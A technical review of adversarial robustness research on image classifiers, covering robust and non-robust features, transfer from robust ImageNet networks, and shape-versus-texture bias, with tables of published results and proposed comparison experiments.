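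Ilyas and colleagues argue that ordinary networks are vulnerable because they rely on useful features that are not robust. If so, ordinary training on images with those features removed should produce a robust network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead attributes the vulnerability to superposition, in which a layer encodes more features than it has dimensions.

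### Rebuilding a dataset from a representation

Nobody can list a dataset's non-robust features and delete them, so Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network as a filter:

1. Train a ResNet-50 adversarially on CIFAR-10 with a Euclidean budget of 0.5. Let φ(x) be its representation of image x.
2. For each training image x with label y, pick another training image at random, whatever its class.
3. Change this second image by gradient descent, in 1,000 steps of length 0.1, so that its representation comes as close as possible to φ(x).
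4. Store the result with the label y.
5. Train a new network on the stored images in the ordinary way, and test it on the original test images.

The starting image must be random. Gradient descent mainly changes what the robust network responds to and leaves the rest of the image roughly as it was, including the non-robust features of the starting image's own class. Because the starting image is chosen at random, these features don't help the new network predict y.

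Suppose the robust network in the coordinate example uses only the strong coordinate. A rebuilt input then has y in the strong coordinate and 0.1y′ in each weak one, where y′ is the class of the starting input. Since y′ matches y only half the time, any weight on the weak coordinates hurts at least as much as it helps. Ordinary training on rebuilt inputs therefore gives them no weight, and the resulting classifier resists the attack that fooled the one trained on the original data.

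The table gives the results for real images as percentage accuracy on the original test set. The budgets are Euclidean and small. A budget of 0.25 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each pixel value by about 1/255.

| Training | Clean | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from an ordinary network | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
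| Ordinary, images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| The same, starting from noise | 84.10 | 48.27 | 29.40 |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |

The second row is the control, and it shows that rebuilding images does not by itself make a network robust, so the gain in the third row must come from the source network. Ilyas and colleagues also ran PGD for up to 2,500 steps and tried a second attack loss, and accuracy levelled off at about 48%. This plateau suggests that the robustness is real, although both attacks follow gradients. Other architectures gave the same results, so the images do not simply encode the source network's weights.

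Much of the source network's robustness does not transfer to the new network. At a budget of 0.25, the new network had 77.33% accuracy on the rebuilt images it had trained on, 62.49% on unseen images rebuilt in the same way, and 48.27% on the original test images. About half of the drop comes from overfitting and the other half from the difference between rebuilt and real images.

The new network had no adversarial training, and its only penalty was an ordinary weight decay of 0.0005. Its robustness came from the data, so ordinary training doesn't always produce a vulnerable network. This result doesn't show that adversarial training is the only way to obtain a suitable source network.

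### Learning from mislabelled images

The companion experiment tests whether non-robust features are enough to classify images. Ilyas and colleagues took each training image, chose a target class, and perturbed the image by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5 so that an ordinary network would assign it to that class. They labelled the perturbed image with the target class, so a person might see a dog labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on clean, correctly labelled ones.

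In one version they chose the target class at random, and in the other they always used the next class in the list. With next-class targets, a network that learned from the visible object would predict the next class at test time. Accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set was 63.3% with random targets and 43.7% with next-class targets, against 10% for guessing. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, it was 87.9% and 64.4%. The CIFAR-10 network trained on next-class targets predicted the next class for only 16.2% of test images, so it had learned more from the invisible perturbations than from the objects.

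Perturbations made with an adversarially trained network gave a very different result. The new network had 25.2% accuracy with random targets and 5.8% with next-class targets, where it predicted the next class for 65.5% of images. These perturbations contained little that predicted the target class, so the network learned from the visible objects.

### Objections and replies

The online journal *Distill* published six comments on this work in August 2019. The same six researchers replied to all of them in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019).

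Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the perturbations also contain faint robust features. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can move it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature is initially uncorrelated with the label, but each attack moves it slightly toward the target class, creating a small correlation that a network can learn from. To measure this leakage, Goh trained a new linear classifier on only the ten features of a robust linear classifier. With random targets, it reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. Goh compares this with a total accuracy of 88%, but that matches the figure for the nine-class ImageNet, and the CIFAR-10 total was 63.3%. Leakage therefore explains at least a quarter of the accuracy above guessing (13.5 of 53.3 points), and nonlinear robust features might explain more.

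With next-class targets, Goh's classifier had 6.81% accuracy, which is worse than guessing, so there was no sign of leakage. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed this version to exclude it. This defends the 43.7% result well, but the 63.3% result should not be attributed to non-robust features alone.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. Ordinary PGD lowers the loss for the target class on one network. Nakkiran's attack also keeps the loss for the true class low on ten other networks of the same design, so the perturbation exploits a quirk of the attacked network. The first column of figures shows how often the perturbation also made a freshly trained network predict the target. The last two columns show what a network predicts on clean test images after training on next-class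 targets. All figures are percentages.

| Attack | Transfers to a new network | Predicts the true class | Predicts the next class |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 per pixel | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran's attack, 8/255 per pixel | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| PGD, Euclidean 2.5 | 82.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Nakkiran's attack, Euclidean 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had meant to show only that some adversarial examples arise from useful features, not that all do, so fixing the "bugs" would not be enough. They also took the failure to transfer as support for their view, since networks that learn the same fragile features should share adversarial examples. Both replies are fair. Engstrom and colleagues add that networks trained on their next-class images learn more from non-robust features than from robust ones. This holds for their dataset (43.7% against 16.2%),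 but Nakkiran's per-pixel PGD gave the opposite result, so which features the networks learn more from depends on the attack.

Nakkiran also constructed a problem in which every reasonable feature is robust. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule withstands per-pixel changes of up to 0.9. A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 such images was still robust after one pass through the data, but by the time it fitted 99.9% of them, it failed on almost every test image at a per-pixel change of 0.01. Fitting the wrong labels forces the network to give opposite answers to nearly identical images, so its output changes sharply when the input changes slightly.

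An explicit penalty looks well suited to this second kind of vulnerability. A penalty on the input gradient discourages steep changes in the network's output, so it should make the network less likely to fit the wrong labels, and it doesn't have to change which pattern the network uses. In the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, by contrast, the fragile patterns do predict the class, so a penalty has to make the network rely on other patterns.

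Another objection is that the definition of a feature allows a combination of a useful, robust pattern and a fragile, useless one to count as useful and non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues concede this, but point out that such mixtures cannot explain the next-class result. An attack would flip only the useless part, and the new network would learn to connect the robust part with the wrong label.

Another comment dealt with style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another by matching a network's activations. Style transfer works well with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 but fails with an ordinary one. It also works with an ordinary VGG, an older design. To find out why, Engstrom and colleagues measured how far a small perturbation can move a layer's output, relative to the usual distance between the outputs for two images. By this measure, the first few layers of the ordinary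 VGG were almost as robust as those of the adversarially trained ResNet, and the more robust layers gave better style transfer. Robust layers, and at least one of their practical benefits, can therefore come from the architecture.

### Inverting a representation

Klabunde and colleagues compared networks by inverting representations, which means searching for an image that has a given representation. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom and colleagues, 2019) found that robust representations are approximately invertible, so the search recovers something close to the original image. An ordinary network's representation does not allow this without extra constraints on the search. According to Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, the 2019 paper's hypothesis is that adversarial training makes a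 network ignore signals that people also ignore, and so brings its features closer to human ones.

Ilyas and colleagues found the same contrast in datasets they built by optimizing images from random noise for 10,000 steps. Images made to match the robust network's representations of the originals resembled the originals, but those made to match an ordinary network's representations did not. A new network trained on the images matched to the ordinary network had only 45.60% clean accuracy.

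Smoothness explains part of this. If a network's representation changes by at most K per unit of input change, the search must move the image by at least the distance between the two representations divided by K. A smooth network therefore requires a large change, and if its gradients resemble images, that change should look like the target. Networks trained with an input-gradient penalty have both properties, so their representations should also be invertible, but the search, like image generation, moves far from real images, where the penalised Swin-B is less smooth than the adversarially trained one.

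### The same experiments with a penalised network

Ilyas and colleagues used only ordinary and adversarially trained networks to rebuild datasets. Their procedure needs only the representation and its gradients from each network, so it would work just as well with a network trained under an input-gradient penalty. Rebuilding a dataset from such a network would show whether the penalty removes non-robust features or only weakens them.

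A student network trained on rebuilt images inherits the source network's features, but not how strongly the source weighted them. Suppose a penalised network still encodes a fragile pattern at a hundredth of its usual strength. An attack can hardly exploit the pattern, so the network is robust. But if the search that rebuilds the images matches the representation exactly, it restores the pattern in full, and the student can rely on it. Two source networks with the same robust accuracy could therefore produce very different students. If the penalised network's students were about as robust as those of an adversarially trained network, the penalty would have removed fragile features to a similar extent.

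Such an experiment needs source networks matched on robust accuracy and, as the reference, a second adversarially trained network from another seed. The search should stop at the same relative distance for each source, because a looser match leaves out weakly encoded patterns and would make any source look cleaner.

Equally robust students could still use different features, as the networks with the left and right marks did. One can check this by rebuilding the test images from each source and testing each student on both sets. If one source uses only the left mark and the other only the right, each student will do well on its own set and perform at chance on the other.

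The mislabelled images can also be used to test a penalised network. Next-class perturbations made with an adversarially trained source led a new network to predict mostly the next class. If perturbations made with a penalised source did the same, the penalised network would have few fragile features for the attack to use, at least at that perturbation budget.

### Transfer from ImageNet

Transfer learning reuses a network trained on a source task for a different target task. In fixed-feature transfer, the experimenter freezes the network and trains only a new last layer on its representation, so the result depends directly on which features the network has. In full-network transfer, training on the target task updates all the weights, so the original features are only a starting point.

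Salman and colleagues trained ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and two wider versions of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, both normally and adversarially, with a range of limits on the Euclidean size of the adversarial perturbations. They then transferred the networks to twelve image classification tasks. For each task they chose the best architecture and perturbation limit using one set of random seeds, then measured accuracy using another, averaged over ten runs.

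| Target task | Fixed, ordinary | Fixed, robust | Full, ordinary | Full, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 38.52 | 44.24 | 86.19 | 86.26 |
| Birdsnap | 48.40 | 50.75 | 75.90 | 76.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29 | 95.50 | 97.72 | 98.70 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08 | 81.16 | 86.20 | 89.22 |
| Caltech-101 | 90.01 | 92.54 | 94.85 | 95.67 |
| Caltech-256 | 82.87 | 85.16 | 86.54 | 87.92 |
| Cars | 44.54 | 51.35 | 91.37 | 91.37 |
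| Textures (DTD) | 70.32 | 70.38 | 76.11 | 77.05 |
| Flowers | 91.83 | 92.05 | 97.13 | 96.94 |
| Food | 65.73 | 69.32 | 88.61 | 89.10 |
| Pets | 91.92 | 92.08 | 94.43 | 94.36 |
| Scenes (SUN397) | 56.02 | 58.80 | 63.90 | 64.97 |

With fixed features, the robust networks scored higher on all twelve tasks, though by less than a quarter of a point on textures, flowers and pets. The gains were 14 and 21 points on the two CIFAR datasets and averaged 2.7 points on the other ten tasks. With full-network transfer, the average gain over all twelve tasks fell to 0.75 points, which would be consistent with further training making up for a poorer start. The robust networks were still significantly better on eight tasks and about equal on the other four.

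Salman and colleagues found a similar result when they used ImageNet networks as the starting point for systems that locate or outline objects. The best robust network beat the ordinary one on every task. Utrera and colleagues reached similar conclusions at the same time in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020), where they also varied the length of training and the amount of data.

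These gains came despite much lower accuracy on the source task, which usually predicts poor transfer. In Salman and colleagues' results for three architectures, adversarial training with a budget of 3 lowered ImageNet accuracy by 15 to 20 points compared with ordinary training, but raised CIFAR-10 accuracy after full-network transfer by 0.4 to 1.2 points. Among robust networks, as among ordinary ones, the more accurate networks transferred better. They conclude that accuracy and robustness each improve transfer when the other is held fixed.

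As the layers grew wider, transfer accuracy kept rising for robust networks but levelled off or fell for ordinary ones.

No single budget suited all the tasks. The best budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, and about a tenth as large for the others. Salman and colleagues explain this with a task in which the class depends only on whether one pixel is 0 or d. A network trained to ignore all changes of size ε cannot tell the classes apart if d is smaller than ε. Robust training at a large budget should therefore hurt tasks that depend on fine detail.

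CIFAR images are 32 pixels wide, so they lack fine detail when enlarged to ImageNet size. In a rough test of the effect of resolution, Salman and colleagues shrank the images of all twelve tasks to 32 pixels and enlarged them again. The curves of accuracy against budget became much like those for CIFAR. Part of the benefit at large budgets may therefore be a tolerance for blurred images. Training on blurred photographs might produce the same tolerance, so a comparison of adversarial training with penalties needs to include a network trained that way to check.

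### Penalties and relative transfer

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Models may not Transfer Better*, argue that adversarial training improves transfer because it acts as a regulariser, and that robustness is neither necessary nor sufficient for better transfer. In one argument, they suppose that the images of both tasks lie on the same thin surface. Accuracy on either task then depends only on how the network behaves on that surface, but an attack can move an image off it. In principle, a network could therefore be arbitrarily fragile off the surface and still transfer just as well. The argument is valid, but it doesn't show whether training produces such networks.

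Their main theorem bounds how much worse a network does on the target than on the source. Let F be the set of feature extractors (all the layers but the last) that a training method can produce. Each extractor has one best last layer for the source and another for the target, and d is the largest difference between the two resulting losses over all extractors in F. The target loss exceeds the source loss by at most d. Stronger regularisation shrinks F, so d can only fall or stay the same.

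The bound limits the gap between the source and target losses, but the target loss can still be high. If the only extractor in F gives every image the same features, and each task has ten equally common classes, then d is zero but the network does no better than chance on either task. Xu and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off that a smaller F may raise the source loss.

In the experiments they transferred ResNet-18 networks from CIFAR-10 to SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and from ImageNet to CIFAR-10. They retrained only the last layer and scored each network by relative transfer accuracy:

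(target − source) − (target₀ − source₀),

where "target" and "source" are the network's accuracies on the two tasks and the subscript 0 marks an ordinary network. Rearranging the terms gives

(target − target₀) + (source₀ − source),

which is the accuracy gained on the new task plus the accuracy lost on the old one. A network can therefore raise its score by getting worse at the source task. Suppose an ordinary network has 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 50% on SVHN. A network that guesses on both, with 10% each, scores +45.

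The same problem affects adversarially trained networks. In one of Salman and colleagues' three architectures, adversarial training lowered ImageNet accuracy from 73.66% to 56.78% and raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 96.08% to 97.27%. The score is +18.1, of which 16.9 points come from the drop in ImageNet accuracy and 1.2 from the gain on CIFAR-10.

Xu and colleagues varied three kinds of regularisation over a range of strengths and measured robust accuracy with 20-step PGD at a budget of 0.25:

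- **The last layer.** They changed the size of its weights, either with a penalty or by fixing the norm directly. A larger last layer should make the features feeding into it smaller. As its norm grew, relative transfer rose and robust accuracy fell, with a correlation of around −0.9 between the two.
- **The Jacobian of the feature extractor.** They used the penalty of Hoffman and colleagues on the derivatives of the representation. Stronger penalties raised relative transfer, but at high strength they greatly reduced robust accuracy.
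- **Weight decay on the feature extractor.** The pattern was the same as for the Jacobian penalty.

In these cases, robustness and relative transfer clearly move in opposite directions. But Xu and colleagues attribute the fall in robust accuracy under strong penalties to lower accuracy on the source task, which by definition raises the relative transfer score. That score alone therefore cannot show that the features became more useful in the sweeps over the Jacobian penalty and weight decay.

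The last-layer sweep has another problem, because rescaling can enlarge the last layer's weights and shrink the features without changing any output. The smaller features contain the same information, but a new last layer trained on them with a fixed learning rate and weight decay will reach a different solution. Scaling all features to the same variance before fitting the new layer would remove this effect.

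Xu and colleagues report that, in some cases, networks with basic regularisation reach higher absolute accuracy on the target task than both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. One such case refutes the claim that only adversarial training improves transfer, but it doesn't show that the two methods produce the same features. The main comparisons vary each penalty separately and don't match penalised and adversarially trained networks on clean or robust accuracy, so a difference in transfer could come from the method, its strength or the source accuracy.

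Augmenting the training images with random noise, or storing their colours with fewer bits, raised relative transfer. Small amounts of either also raised robust accuracy, while large amounts lowered it. Rotating or shifting the images had no obvious effect. For transfer from ImageNet to CIFAR-10, blurring the images or shrinking and re-enlarging them raised relative transfer but lowered robustness. This fits the suspicion that the large CIFAR gains that Salman and colleagues found come partly from a tolerance for missing detail, although here too a loss of source accuracy in itself raises the score.

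All the networks in these transfer experiments were convolutional classifiers from 2022 or earlier. The two closely matched Swin-B networks of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues would allow a more direct comparison on a newer architecture. Fitting a new last layer to each network for each of the twelve tasks would take little computation, and a difference in target accuracy could hardly be due to a difference in source accuracy.

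## Reliance on shape and texture

People usually recognise a cat by its outline, even if its surface looks like elephant skin. Ordinary image classifiers often call it an elephant. Adversarially trained classifiers classify by shape much more often, and researchers commonly cite this as a sign that their features are closer to human ones. The effect is large on the standard test and grows with the perturbation budget. It is less clear whether these networks have also become better at using shape, and some of the results fit a simpler explanation, that the networks ignore fine detail.

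### The cue-conflict test

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018) used style transfer to make images with the shape of one class and the texture of another. One image combines a photograph of a cat with a close-up of elephant skin. An ordinary ResNet-50 gave the skin alone an 81.4% probability of being an Indian elephant. For the combined image, its top three classes were Indian elephant (63.9%), indri (a lemur, 26.4%) and black swan (9.6%).

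On this image, "elephant" counts as a texture decision and "cat" as a shape decision. Any other answer counts as neither. If a network makes n_s shape decisions and n_t texture decisions over the whole test set, then

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t).

The test set has 1,280 images from 16 broad classes, such as cat, clock and truck. A network with 200 shape decisions and 700 texture decisions scores 200/900, or 0.22, and the other 380 images don't count toward the score.

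Geirhos and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on a stylised version of ImageNet, and it learned to rely on shape. The architecture alone therefore does not determine whether a network relies on shape or texture.

### Stylised, shuffled and silhouetted images

Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, concluded that adversarial training makes networks rely more on shape. They stylised or saturated images, which changes or removes texture but keeps shapes and edges. They also patch-shuffled images, cutting them into a grid and rearranging the pieces, which destroys shape but keeps local texture as long as the pieces are not too small.

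After shuffling, ordinary networks stayed confident in the true class, but adversarially trained networks became much less confident in it. In most experiments, networks trained against stronger attacks were more sensitive to shuffling. The comparison covered only images the networks had classified correctly before shuffling, so lower clean accuracy does not explain the difference. On the finest grid, all networks did about equally badly because too little information was left.

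Shuffling also creates new edges where the pieces meet. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of these edges in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They copied only the borders of the shuffled pieces onto the unshuffled image, which left the shape nearly intact. With an eight-by-eight grid, an ordinary ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy with the borders alone and 7% after a full shuffle. Adversarially trained networks respond most strongly to changes at edges, so false edges may disturb them more than they disturb ordinary networks. This could explain part of the drop that Zhang and Zhu saw.

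In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) tested networks on images with random textures, images reduced to pure black and white, and silhouettes, which have no texture. Adversarially trained networks did better than ordinary ones on all three sets. Because these results are accuracies and not ratios, a loss of texture use alone cannot produce them. They are the most direct evidence that adversarial training helps a network classify by shape, at least when the shape is a solid, high-contrast area.

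### Scores at different budgets

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, scored twelve adversarially trained ResNet-50s from the collection that Salman and colleagues had used to study transfer. They also built an alternative test, REFINED-BIAS, which shows a network one cue at a time. Its shape images are white contours on a black background, and its texture images are rearranged patches cut from inside the object. Ten of its classes have a distinctive shape, such as hourglass, and ten have a distinctive texture, such as strawberry.

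For each image, a network's score is 1 divided by the rank it gives the correct class, so first place scores 1 and second place scores 0.5. Kim and colleagues call the average scores shape sensitivity and texture sensitivity. The table shows results for nine of the twelve networks, along with an ordinary network and one trained on both stylised and ordinary images.

| Training | Cue-conflict shape bias | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
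|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Adversarial, 0.5/255 per pixel | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Adversarial, 1/255 per pixel | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Adversarial, 2/255 per pixel | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Adversarial, 4/255 per pixel | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Adversarial, 8/255 per pixel | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Adversarial, Euclidean 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Adversarial, Euclidean 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
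| Adversarial, Euclidean 3 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Adversarial, Euclidean 5 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Stylised and ordinary images | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

The cue-conflict score rises with every increase in the budget, but shape sensitivity does not. The mildest adversarial training raised shape sensitivity under both kinds of budget, while larger budgets lowered it. Training on stylised images raised shape sensitivity more than any adversarial training did, but produced a lower cue-conflict score than most of the adversarially trained networks had. Small differences between neighbouring rows mean little, because there is only one network per budget and the sensitivities vary irregularly (0.51 at a Euclidean budget of 0.1, for instance).

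### Preference and ability

Shape bias is a ratio, so it can rise without any increase in the use of shape. At a shape bias of 0.22, a network makes 3.5 texture decisions for every shape decision, and at 0.74 it makes 0.35. A 90% fall in texture decisions could produce the whole change, even if the number of shape decisions stayed the same. The score also leaves out most answers, because it counts only those that match the image's shape or texture class. Kim and colleagues found that when convolutional networks could choose among all the classes, they picked the shape class for 4% of cue-conflict images on average and the texture class for 21%.

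However, texture sensitivity fell only from 0.57 to 0.50, so the adversarially trained networks could still recognise textures shown alone. REFINED-BIAS measures how well a network uses one cue, whereas the cue-conflict test measures which cue it follows when shape and texture disagree. A network may still recognise a strawberry by its surface but go by the outline when the two conflict. The results in the table are compatible if adversarial training changes which cue a network prefers much more than its ability to recognise texture.

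Kim and colleagues instead attribute the high cue-conflict scores to a flaw in the test. They argue that adversarial training uses perturbations too small to change the visible shape or texture, so it should favour neither cue. This assumes the answer to what the test is meant to measure. Training against small perturbations can still favour one cue over another, as the earlier example of a strong mark and a faint one showed.

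With their own test, Kim and colleagues found no significant difference in preference for shape or texture between the ordinary network and the twelve adversarially trained ones (p = 0.489). The difference was significant (p = 0.006) with classes that are less distinctive in shape or texture, but they regard those classes as a poor basis for measuring bias. They also applied two other tests to the same networks. The one based on the method of Burgert and colleagues detected a difference, but the one that fills silhouettes with textures did not.

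The drop in both sensitivities at large budgets may simply reflect lower accuracy. Salman and colleagues found in their transfer experiments that adversarial training at such budgets clearly lowered ImageNet accuracy. An ordinary AlexNet, with 57% accuracy on ImageNet, had a shape sensitivity of 0.36 and a texture sensitivity of 0.56. The ResNet-50 trained at a Euclidean budget of 3 had a shape sensitivity of 0.49 and a texture sensitivity of 0.50. This suggests that the robust network relies more on shape than an ordinary network of similar accuracy, but the two designs are too different for a firm conclusion.

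A higher shape score also may not be an improvement, because its relation to accuracy depends on the images used to measure it. According to Kim and colleagues, Gavrikov and Keuper reported in 2024 that, among networks with the same architecture but different training, those with a stronger texture preference were more accurate. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with the cue-conflict test, but with their own images, the more accurate networks had a stronger shape preference.

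There is good reason to doubt the cue-conflict images. People in Kim and colleagues' study identified the shape class in 78% of them but the texture class in only 42%. Burgert and colleagues add that style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so a network that pools evidence from the whole image gets more evidence for the texture class.

Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, measured shape bias without style transfer. They made shape images by smoothing colour along edges but not across them, and texture images by filling irregular cells with random pieces of the picture. Across 43 pretrained classifiers, a shape-bias score from these images correlated strongly with the cue-conflict score, so the cue-conflict score is not merely a by-product of style transfer. The new score is also a ratio,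 so it supports ranking networks by preference more than claims about how well they use shape.

### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues dispute the premise that ordinary convolutional networks prefer texture. They removed one cue at a time from photographs and measured the networks' accuracy. They suppressed texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but spares strong edges. They broke up global shape by cutting each image into a three-by-three grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a six-by-six grid. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

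| Observer | Texture suppressed | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98 | 97 | 76 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80 | 83 | 28 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87 | 94 | 62 |

They conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning the form of an object's parts, and that better training reduces this reliance. But the shuffle suppressed shape more strongly than the filter suppressed texture. In their measurements on ImageNet images, a filter with nearly the same settings left 55% of the local variance and 49% of the high-frequency energy, while the six-by-six shuffle left only about 15 to 20% of the edge structure. A filter that removed texture as thoroughly might have harmed performance far more. The shuffle also adds false edges, and any harm they cause is attributed to the loss of shape.

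*Err on the Side of Texture* (Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel, 2024) offers opposing evidence from unaltered photographs. Accuracy differed by up to 66% between images with the usual texture of their class and images with another texture. But the paper identifies an image's texture by comparing the network's output for that image with its outputs for pure textures. A photograph that the network mistakes for a honeycomb therefore tends to count as having a honeycomb-like texture, so part of the accuracy difference comes from the method itself. People chose the same texture label as this method in 61% of cases, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

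Burgert and colleagues did not test an adversarially trained network. If they are right about ordinary networks, adversarial training might shift reliance from local to global shape, or from weak local patterns to strong ones. A score with only two categories would record either change as a move from texture to shape.

### Fine detail as a rival explanation

The spatial frequency of a pattern is the number of times it repeats over a given distance. Much of the detail in fur and skin is at high frequencies, where contrast in photographs is usually low. Suppose fur makes the brightness vary by 3/255 around its average, while the outline of the animal is a step of 60/255. An attack that can change each pixel by up to 4/255 can cancel or reverse the fur pattern but hardly affects the outline. Adversarial training would then teach the network to ignore the fur, and its shape score would go up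 even if it had learned nothing new about shape.

Other methods could have the same effect. Blurring the training images removes the fur pattern, and adding noise makes it harder to detect. A penalty on the input gradient should also discourage the network from using the pattern, by the argument about faint marks. If the explanation is right, adversarially trained networks should still use bold, coarse textures such as a zebra's stripes, which would fit their small loss of texture sensitivity.

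Learning to ignore fine detail might reconcile the results for silhouettes with those for contours. A silhouette is a large uniform area with most of its contrast at low frequencies, while the contours in REFINED-BIAS are thin lines with more of their contrast at high frequencies. A network that ignores fine detail could therefore do better than an ordinary one on silhouettes and worse on contours. Testing networks on blurred versions of both kinds of image would check this.

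Some experiments with altered training images support the explanation. Burgert and colleagues cite Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020), who found that blurring training images raised shape bias more than changing the architecture did. But in tests by Kim and colleagues, augmentation had a much smaller effect than adversarial training. A ResNet-50 trained with OpticsAugment, which imitates lens aberrations, scored 0.27 on cue conflict, and four others trained with texture-distorting augmentations scored between 0.32 and 0.36. Even the network with the weakest per-pixel adversarial training scored 0.41. Nobody had matched the strengths of the augmentations and the adversarial training, so heavier blurring might close the gap.

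Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024), in *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, trained ResNet-50s on 100 ImageNet classes with 39 kinds of augmentation, including blur and noise. Networks with a higher shape bias usually did better on images with an altered style, such as sketches and silhouettes, but worse on noisy or otherwise degraded images. If a high shape bias came mainly from ignoring fine detail, one would expect these networks to tolerate noise better. The gain on altered styles is partly due to overlap in the tests, because one of the five style datasets is the cue-conflict set used to measure shape bias. The noise result weakens the frequency account of shape bias in general, but the study did not include adversarial training, so it did not test that account for robust networks.

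Across trained networks, however, shape bias correlates with robustness. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) ran AutoAttack on 118 networks at budgets of up to 1/255 and compared the results with 106 measures of similarity to human or animal vision and of performance on visual tasks. Scores for choosing the shape class in cue-conflict images were among the strongest correlates of robust accuracy. They also cite Subramanian and colleagues (2023), who found that differences between the frequencies that people and networks use explain both shape bias and robustness. The correlation could arise because the frequencies a network uses affect both properties, or because adversarial training directly increases reliance on shape. Distinguishing these explanations requires training networks with blur, noise and adversarial examples and comparing them at equal accuracy.

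### Networks trained with penalties

None of these studies reports a shape-bias score for a network trained with an input-gradient, Jacobian or spectral-norm penalty. The closest result is from Jeon, Kim and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that using an L1 penalty to make activations sparse shifts networks from texture to shape. Indirect evidence suggests that input-gradient penalties would also increase shape bias. Adversarial training at a budget of only 1/255 raised the cue-conflict score from 0.22 to 0.50, and at budgets that small a matching gradient penalty should produce nearly the same network. Input gradients correlate equally with image edges in the two Swin-B networks of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, but textures have edges too, so this result does not show whether a gradient penalty increases shape bias.

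The missing comparison could start with those two networks, an ordinary Swin-B, one trained on blurred images and one trained on noisy images, all matched by the protocol described earlier. The experimenter should report the numbers of shape and texture decisions as well as their ratio, and add accuracy on silhouettes, contours and isolated textures. If the penalised network matches the adversarially trained one on all of these but the networks trained on blurred and noisy images do not, the shift towards shape does not require a search for adversarial examples, and a general loss of fine detail is unlikely to explain it. If all four altered networks score alike, the result supports the frequency explanation most. A higher score for adversarial training alone would be the first evidence that it changes the use of shape in a way that an input-gradient penalty does not reproduce. The published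 scores come from convolutional networks, so the experimenter should repeat the comparison on a ResNet-50, using a smooth activation function so that the penalty trains properly.

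## Features inside the network

Researchers use shape scores and transfer tests to infer a network's features from its outputs. Since 2025, several groups have instead looked for features in the activations, counting them, measuring how much they overlap and tracing which parts of the network use them. Their experiments compare adversarial training only with ordinary training, not with an explicit penalty, so they show what adversarial training changes but not whether a penalty would change the same things.

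### Superposition in a toy model

Gorton and Lewis, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, worked with a small network that compresses a list x of 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructs it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column wᵢ of W is the direction in the hidden layer that stands for feature i. Before the bias and the rectifier, the reconstruction of feature j is

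‖wⱼ‖²xⱼ + Σ (wⱼ·wᵢ)xᵢ, summed over all i other than j.

The sum is interference from the other features. It would vanish if all the directions were at right angles to each other, but 20 dimensions have room for only 20 such directions. Representing more features than dimensions is called superposition. It works on ordinary data if most features are zero at any one time, because the interference is then small enough for a negative bias to suppress.

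An attacker can make the small terms add up. For 100 directions of length 1 in 20 dimensions, the squared overlaps (wⱼ·wᵢ)² of all ordered pairs, including each direction with itself, total at least 100²/20 = 500. The typical overlap between two different features is therefore at least about 0.2. If all these overlaps have this size, changing each of the other 99 features by 0.02, with signs chosen so that the effects add, moves the reconstruction of feature j by about 0.4. The whole change has a Euclidean length of about 0.2, and a change of that length to feature j alone would move its reconstruction by only about 0.2.

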